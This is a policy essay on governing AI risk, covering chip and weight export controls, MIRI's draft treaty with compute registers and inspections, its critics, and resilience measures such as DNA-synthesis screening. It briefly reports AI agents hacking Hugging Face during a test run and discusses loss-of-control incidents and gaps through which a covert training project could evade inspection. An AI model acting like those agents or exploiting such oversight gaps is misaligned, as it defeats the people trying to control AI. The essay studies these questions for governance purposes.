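A better reply to the objection that controls are brittle is that the benefits they provide before a leak mostly remain afterward. If a company keeps a model secret for eight months before someone steals it, defenders have still had eight months to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that nonproliferation gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The objection's point about attention is still valid. If officials treat a control as a permanent solution and prepare nothing, they will be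 worse off when it fails than if they had never trusted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to market concentration. They compare a widely used model to Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers that ran it. And if only a few companies can build leading models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research requires.

Some of this concentration would exist anyway, because few organizations can pay for frontier training. The effect of a control also depends on how much it forbids. A ban on publishing expert-level virology models would leave weaker open models available, and several companies could still compete to sell hosted versions of the strong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer on liability and research. A large company can survive a legal judgment that would bankrupt a small one, so liability, which Hendrycks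 and colleagues propose as an alternative to licensing, could also push small developers out of the market. And outside researchers can't examine a model's weights through an API.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that enforcement gets harder as training gets cheaper. Governments can watch a few huge data centers, but this becomes impractical as costs fall, and restrictions would have to become "increasingly draconian" to keep working. Like Toner's uranium comparison, this argument applies to attempts to hold back a fixed capability and is much weaker against controls on the frontier. A government can raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow, so that the controls never cover small actors. Older capabilities then fall below the threshold and spread, so such a control can only provide delay, perhaps six months at the current pace if it triples a developer's costs.

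But enforcement can become more intrusive even when the threshold stays high. BIS has expanded its chip controls since October 2022, and the November rule went further because companies had found a way around the earlier ones. Data center operators in Singapore or Brazil now have reason to check who ultimately owns each large customer. Evasion would have driven this expansion even if training had not become any cheaper.

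A model cannot easily tell a criminal from a researcher by reading a single request, so a developer may want to give it more information about the user. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a chatbot that reads a user's web search history to judge intent. Checking the identity of the few customers who want help with dangerous biology would be less invasive than reading everyone's history. Many more customers would need checking for hacking, where harmful and honest requests look alike.

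### The dispute over open weights

Khawam argues that developers lose control of model weights once they are public, so export controls can reduce the risks only at the right chokepoints, meaning inputs or steps that few actors control and others cannot easily avoid. Candidates include chips used for training and weights that are still secret. The US government has strengthened its control over chips but given up one over weights. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights.

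Published weights became a political issue in the summer of 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Technology companies campaigned against the idea. Their open letter, published on Nvidia's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models lower costs and let customers control their own data. The version published by Microsoft (2026) says that the country's leadership in AI will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips. But the letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control them after release.

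Critics of a ban disagree about what to do instead. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, recommends mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but argues that the industry went too far if it wanted open models to be exempt from rules on risk. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous at the point of use. It proposes regulating the cloud services, programming interfaces and identity systems through which people reach a model, instead of chips and models themselves. That would work for hosted models, but the essay also supports the spread of defensive open-source tools, and people who run those on their own machines would not be subject to these controls.

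Any American ban would also raise legal and practical doubts. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include constitutional speech protections in case they are. The US government faced similar legal trouble when it tried to control encryption software. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban.

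A US-only ban would also do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since criminals elsewhere could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if that is true, chip controls could delay misuse by slowing the companies whose weights criminals download.

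Beijing has more power over the supply of open weights than Washington does, because the best open models are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. In the autumn the government announced draft export controls. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, sees the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models.

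If China stopped its companies from publishing model weights, the models already online would remain there, so the effect would appear only as the frontier advanced. In early December, the best American open model was about six months behind the frontier, and the best Chinese one was about three. A halt could therefore add roughly three months to the lag of open models, unless American developers released stronger ones. That is about as much as the rough estimate for doubling Moonshot's release interval.

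## Treaties and international agencies

A government that restrains only its own developers can expect foreign ones to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped advancing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A treaty could provide more time if it bound every country able to build advanced AI, and an international agency could check that members complied.

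### The argument from precedent

The usual model for an international AI agency is the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. In the TIME essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organization that polices the ban on chemical weapons. In May 2023, Robinson compared AI with the start of the nuclear age as chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders that wants an international AI safety body. In the same week as the TIME essay, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated much as nuclear weapons are, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

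The outgoing UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for far-reaching worldwide controls at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, describes a meeting of world leaders in New York a week later. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump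 rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His rejection matters more than the 22 countries' declaration because no such scheme can work without the United States.

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on past agreements as precedent, but say that these show a mechanism is feasible, not that it will be effective. Four countries built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. The world has survived that, but Scher and colleagues think a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, would have to work without a single failure. Infectious disease is also an odd precedent for a restriction regime. Health agencies can't license viruses, so they watch for outbreaks and help countries respond, which is closer to resilience. The history supports having some international institution for AI but doesn't settle which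 kind.

### MIRI's off switch

Scher and colleagues belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), defines a Halt as a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, and an Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments impose one on demand. Barnett and Scher want an eventual Halt, but they argue that people who see no need for one should still want the ability to impose it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a similar "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computation.

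The team's draft agreement of November 2025 sets out the off switch in treaty articles. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would run the registers and coordinate inspections, and either council member could veto its decisions.

Countries would start by declaring their hardware. Within 120 days, each would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. The register would list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their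 chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Monitors at chip factories would add new chips to the register. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily sign, but it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They would mainly need to distinguish training from running existing models, which the agreement allows. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables could limit a cluster to running models. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

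The agreement would restrict training according to the amount of computation used. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would hand over its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement would ban larger runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It would also ban further training of older models beyond 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the threshold for the ban on larger runs.

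The draft provides for challenge inspections in cases of suspected cheating. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If a government or company persisted, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Gathering chips in known places also makes them easier to disable.

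A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues partly make up for these weaknesses by letting both countries spy on each other and forbidding them to hide their activities from satellites and other remote sensors. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore depend on intelligence agencies and the threat of retaliation. This is fairly close to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, though a treaty would give each side much better information.

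Better information could decide whether either side takes part. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. A small calculation shows where inspectors come in. Let G be what a country gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival also holds back, and let L be what it loses by holding back when the rival secretly races. If the country believes its rival will comply with probability q, holding back pays when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

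q > L / (L + G).

If the loss from being cheated is three times the gain from cooperation (G), each side's confidence that the other will comply (q) has to be above 75 percent. Inspection can raise q, but it doesn't help with a government whose G is negative, because that government would rather race even if its rival had stopped. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that they can verify and that independent auditors can check. If so, the harder task is to persuade both governments that G is positive.

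### Banning and licensing

MIRI's draft combines a prohibition with an inspectorate. The prohibition would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal AI department. In November, the magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill's terms cover systems people already use. As a national law, it would also face the problem of the six-month lead unless other countries followed.

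Other proposals would let development continue under supervision. The Future of Life Institute wants every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. But Aguirre, who heads the institute, also asks for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly self-improvement, so the two approaches can overlap. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* is milder, suggesting a global observatory for early warnings, an international certification system, a UN framework convention and a study of whether a UN agency is feasible.

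A licensing agency has to decide whether a system is safe enough. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for superintelligence because nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align it. An agency without a reliable test would either refuse everything, which amounts to a ban, or approve systems it didn't understand. A ban avoids that judgment but still has to define what it prohibits. MIRI's team would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

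*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the case for a treaty banning it also depends on two claims the book argues much less fully, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. Scher and colleagues address both, arguing that some AI-enabled weapons will be too hard to defend against and that verification becomes more difficult every year. The second argument is better supported, since it follows from the falling cost of training.

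### The objections of Horowitz, Kahn and Kozyulin

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as an example for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on its scale. The defense researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reply in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) with three reasons why the comparison fails.

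AI is a general-purpose technology whose uses are mostly in ordinary business, whereas the most important use of splitting the atom is a weapon. AI also has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, the few firms that dominate production will not do so forever, and better algorithms can partly replace chips. A country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and even an old bomb transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a slightly older model is still useful.

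Horowitz and Kahn conclude that comparing AI to nuclear technology leads people to expect governments to control more than they can, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. However, they accept that export controls can gain some time.

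These points count most against a treaty that would keep useful AI from most of the world. MIRI's draft would not do that, since members could keep running existing models and training small ones. The evidence from smuggling is also weaker against a treaty that China helps to run. Chinese companies get around American controls because those controls are aimed at them, and they would have less reason to evade limits that bound their American rivals equally. Horowitz and Kahn themselves mention an exception to the point about gradual value, which is that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI more like nuclear weapons. They consider the idea unproven, so the disagreement is more about whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect than about inspection.

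In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, says he thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because nobody could control how the technology spreads. Anyone who calls for a comprehensive ban has to explain how it would be verified, and he considers verification practically impossible. States may keep their most advanced work secret. AI also has many users, serves both civil and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

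### Would it be enough to inspect the largest sites?

Most of the difficulties Kozyulin raises concern the use of AI, and supporters of an agency can answer that inspectors need not follow every user. Frontier training takes place in a small number of enormous data centers. Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and power consumption, and that sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find too. A few companies also do most of the frontier training. A second AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggests that the United States and China could skip elaborate technology for detecting violations and instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

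This is a convincing answer for now about training the next frontier model, but it doesn't help against people who misuse models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than MIRI's proposed ceiling, and many of them are open-weight. The draft concedes that nobody could stop people from using those models, and seeks only to prevent large modifications. More recent open models, such as GLM-5.3, would also remain in circulation. An agency that inspected only the largest sites would limit future capabilities but leave defenders to deal with existing ones.

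Even the limit on modifications has a gap. The draft requires no monitoring of a cluster of 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues calculate could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At that speed, it would reach 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling for further training of an old model, in 73 days. Someone could therefore break that rule in under three months with half a million dollars' worth of chips that no inspector had to know about. Further training can matter a great deal, as it did for GLM-5.3. Scher and colleagues say the monitoring threshold might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the time required but also double the difficulty of finding everyone with enough chips to be covered.

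Kozyulin's point about secrecy also still holds. The reply assumes that inspectors can find the large sites, but a government may try to build one in secret. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from arms control, beginning with the negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963. Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections each would allow. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. AI negotiators might similarly settle for a treaty that covers the visible data centers and omits whatever is easier to hide.

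### How much spread would make a treaty unworkable

Inspecting the largest sites works only while a dangerous model needs a large site. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the smallest cluster inspectors must find shrinks at the same rate. They consider it unclear whether anyone could reliably find sites with 1,000 chips, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

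Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 H100-class chips today, the upper end of Barnett's estimate for a frontier model. The table shows how many years until a smaller cluster would be enough, at different rates of decline in the number of chips needed. The threefold rate is MIRI's, and the sixfold and tenfold rates are among the higher estimates discussed earlier.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | 10,000 chips (fairly easy to find) | 1,000 chips (unclear) | 100 chips (quite difficult) | 16 chips (no monitoring required) |
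|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 21.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.8 years |

If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling at its present pace, a treaty that relied on inspecting chips would start to fail in roughly two to four years, when a covert project could fit into a data center with about 1,000 chips. That point would come one to two years sooner if a dangerous model needed only 10,000 chips today, and later if superintelligence needs far more than today's frontier models do. Once the requirement fell to 16 chips, the register would miss dangerous projects entirely, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. MIRI's team doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks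 it would be wrong to try.

A ban on superintelligence is in a worse position here than an agency that licenses only the most powerful systems. The agency can keep raising its threshold, but the ban has to keep one level of capability out of reach indefinitely, as in Toner's uranium comparison.

MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as chips. The draft would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train, chips more efficient, or training easier to spread over many small sites. If this slowed the yearly decline in the computation needed for training from threefold to 1.5-fold, inspectors would have more than 11 years before the 1,000-chip mark instead of about four. The whole plan depends on the research restrictions, which are also the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues put the number of people able to contribute to frontier research in the thousands or tens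 of thousands, few enough for the agency to interview many of them and place auditors in some organizations. But they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. A single discovery can also have a large effect. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

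The legal precedents for restricting research are mixed. American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, though no court has settled whether this is constitutional when the information comes from a private citizen. Scher and colleagues also cite the arms export rules that the US government applied to encryption and later rolled back.

The spread of capable models could defeat the treaty even if inspectors found every chip. The draft lets people run existing models freely, on the judgment that models in August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to superintelligence by themselves. Once models can do a large share of AI research, running one becomes a way to develop the next. Inspectors would then have to know what each model was working on in every permitted data center, and the authors are unsure how hard that would be. If such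 a model's weights were already public, small unmonitored clusters could run it too.

Barnett and Scher do not specify the point at which compute governance would stop working. Their agenda includes roughly 400 research questions, among them how viable compute governance is and what computing power governments would need to monitor after a Halt. The answers depend on numbers nobody knows, above all how much computation a dangerous system would take.

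This uncertainty is more serious because rapid progress toward global governance may become feasible only in a crisis, as Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns. If the crisis came three years from now, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 at the threefold rate and fewer than 500 at the sixfold rate. Governments might then agree on a ban that they could no longer verify. Scher and colleagues therefore propose introducing their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures that require much less of governments. An early register of chips would be useful to a licensing agency as well as for a ban, and it would be much easier to compile while the hardware that matters is still in buildings visible to satellites.

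## Building a society that can absorb AI harms

Even a successful treaty on frontier training would leave today's models in circulation, and chip controls only delay later models. The harm people do with these models depends partly on how well everyone else has prepared. Bernardi and colleagues call this preparation "adaptation". They define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, which means spotting new risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they work.

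### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three types. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder to carry out or less attractive to try. Defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

An attack on a power grid involves all three. State-level hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. Bernardi and colleagues consider how AI could help a small terrorist group do something similar. Such a group may be more willing to try than a government because it has less to fear from retaliation.

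Suppose a group uses an AI model to look for a way into an electricity company's control systems. As an avoidance measure, governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, which would raise the group's risk of prison. As a defense, the company could use AI to find and fix flaws in its software before the group exploits them, and could share warnings with other utilities. If the group still cuts the power, the remedy is to keep the blackout short and prevent deaths. Hospitals switch to backup generators while engineers restart the grid using a plan they have practiced, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

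The effects of the three types multiply. If a region faces N serious attempts a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does damage D, then

expected yearly damage = N × p × D.

Avoidance reduces N, defense reduces p and remedy reduces D, so halving all three cuts the expected damage by seven-eighths. Controls on chips, weights and access do not combine this well, because an attacker needs to get past only one of them. But increases also multiply. If AI tripled both the number of attempts and their success rate, the expected damage would rise ninefold, and halving all three factors would still leave it an eighth above its original level.

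Measures can also fail together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. A grid restart could stall in the same way if the attack also disabled the phone network.

Backup power would also help if people lost control of an AI system. To contain it, a government might have to shut down networks or even parts of the grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that supplies of food, medicine and emergency power can withstand it. For scenarios that would leave no way to regain control, the paper recommends security engineering in advance, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

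### Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, sorts proposals for resilience into four groups. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labor markets. Another builds the knowledge and skill that other defenses need, for example by funding research on AI risks, bringing technical experts into government and requiring developers to be transparent. A third protects more directly, through early warning systems, defenses against known risks, reporting of AI failures and legal protection for whistleblowers. They call these three groups "no regret" policies because they should help however AI develops.

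The fourth group of measures promotes competition, including through open model releases, gives defenders wide access to AI, and favors a variety of regulators over one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these measures to help if AI remains a normal technology, but acknowledge that the measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

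That advice works for regulators, which a government can merge, and for access programs, which it can close, but not for open releases, where a change of course would affect only later models. Open releases therefore need a stronger justification than the rest of the group. Calling the other three groups "no regret" is also a little generous, since even a harmless policy can use up money that would have done more good elsewhere.

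### Screening synthetic DNA

Biology has one of the most developed resilience programs. Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence, and almost anyone engineering a dangerous virus would need such DNA. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint in biology, after a comparison with more than 200 alternatives. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost $300,000 when scientists first did it in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

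In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, screening is an avoidance measure because it denies attackers a material they need without restricting AI. To a biologist, though, it looks much like a restriction regime, with identity checks and a list of controlled items. It resembles nonproliferation applied to DNA and has some of the same weaknesses.

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites expert estimates that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. ARI's figure is a share of orders and IFP's first target is a share of companies, so the estimate doesn't show that the industry has nearly met the target. A few large companies could account for most of the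 orders, and an attacker could choose a small one that doesn't screen.

IFP's model of attackers' behavior suggests that raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, and that the benefits grow quickly only above 50 or 60 percent. Even 80 percent coverage isn't enough by itself. Suppose 80 percent of companies screen, and each catches 90 percent of the dangerous orders it receives. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 28 percent chance of success, which rises to 63 percent over three attempts if the attacker can try again after each refusal. Screening therefore depends heavily on companies reporting suspicious customers to the police. It also helps if attackers can't tell which companies screen, since the risk of an investigation may then deter them from ordering at all.

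IFP cites a 2025 study in which many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other researchers disputed the study's methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies support the general finding. IFP's contributors also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes research in which AI protein-design software produced variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening did not reliably detect. Revised screening tools did substantially better, but researchers who tested four systems warned that advances in protein design would soon require stronger tools.

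Cost is a smaller obstacle. Free software can compare sequences, and in one study AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without reducing accuracy. IFP also cites British analyses that found mandatory screening would bring the UK £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year.

In November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy backed by verification and penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers,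 machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screening program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, Wang Fang, 2026) reports other concerns from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that attackers could order pieces too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it omits the benchtop machines already in use. Certification could also undermine the uncertainty that IFP wants attackers to face, because grant holders need to know which suppliers qualify, and the same information could help an attacker find one that does not screen.

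The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio strongly supports screening, but in its November update, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) accept that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. Researchers have found new ways to assemble genomes from short fragments, and many current screening procedures may need patches because of AI agents. Monrad and colleagues are optimistic about the fixes but acknowledge that screening might become less robust than they had hoped. They know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Compute thresholds face a similar problem as training gets cheaper.

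### Disease monitoring, stockpiles and recovery plans

Other programs reduce the harm from an outbreak, whether or not someone caused it deliberately. Health officials use monitoring networks to look for signs of a new disease so that they can trace contacts and impose quarantines early. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner leaves officials with an eighth as many cases to handle. Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment then speed up the response, though a stored vaccine helps only against the diseases it was designed for.

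The COVID-19 pandemic showed how slow this can be for a new disease. The vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP expects that a biological attack in the near future would bring a similar response, with lockdowns until vaccines or treatments became available. It therefore presents DNA screening as a way to gain time for better defenses. Gaining time is also part of Hendrycks and colleagues' case for nonproliferation in AI. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness because they would also help in a natural pandemic.

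For critical infrastructure, many measures are ordinary good cybersecurity practice. A utility can separate its networks so that someone who breaks into an office computer cannot reach the control room. It can also keep offline backups so that it can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. A more ambitious project, TRACTOR, run by the American defense research agency DARPA, aims to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust, which would remove a whole class of memory errors that attackers exploit. But in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies still lack adequate defenses.

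In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". They consider plans for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. They found little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harms, and drew their examples from disasters and attacks that did not involve AI. Some of that experience should carry over, since a backup generator works the same way whatever caused the outage. The main doubt is whether the measures would work at a larger scale, since a restart plan that worked after one storm may not be enough if ten utilities are attacked in the same week.

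A newer assessment is only slightly more encouraging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an August statement by AI researchers from many countries, notes that recent incidents have improved the understanding of how to respond, but that gaps in implementation remain and unknown events are difficult to prepare for. For years, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and known how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to prevent them. The statement recommends a shared system for reporting incidents, much as rival aircraft manufacturers pool accident data.

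### Why governments underinvest

Resilience receives little money compared with AI. Bengio and colleagues list grants of up to £4 million in total from the UK's AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support. OpenAI's Stargate data center project alone has pledges of $500 billion over four years.

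This is partly because everyone benefits, while particular organizations have to pay. A DNA company that screens its orders pays for the screening and may lose business to one that doesn't. It also has little reason to expect trouble, since IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

Kapoor and Narayanan add a political explanation. They think decades of accumulated procedures and veto points have left the US government bad at the tasks resilience requires, which are passing laws, allocating money, coordinating many agencies and getting information to the people who run vulnerable systems. Restricting AI companies is more tempting because the president can act alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, and because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

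DNA screening supports this account. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of reactive steps since the poliovirus synthesis of 2002. Support for a general screening requirement is now unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, technologists and former White House officials, called for one in June. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would cover every company selling to American customers and require audits. Large American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation. Yet in November 2026, 24 years after the poliovirus synthesis, NTI was still urging Congress to act.

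The White House could not wait for Congress, so it relied on its control of research grants. Its policy came 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order and will not be fully in force until October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to write the standards and test the screening programs, but only if it has the money. By contrast, the Commerce Department's rule on renting chips was in force by the end of November 2026.

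But the chip rule was easier mainly because Congress had already given the department power over exports. An executive can order a restriction alone only where it already has such power. A global ban on large training runs would need the agreement of rival governments, which is harder to get than an act of Congress. Screening can sometimes spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to the American market. At least one German company has already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

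### Whether resilience asks less of a society

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience requires significant investment but is still far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they do not put a figure on either. DNA screening has a modest cost, but that is no basis for estimating the cost of protecting every hospital, school and power company. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* goes further and calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable". That is plausible for an automatic cutoff switch in a data center, but less so for the paper's larger priorities, such as secure food supplies and spare capacity in the power system, which need sustained public investment, something Kapoor and Narayanan say governments are bad at.

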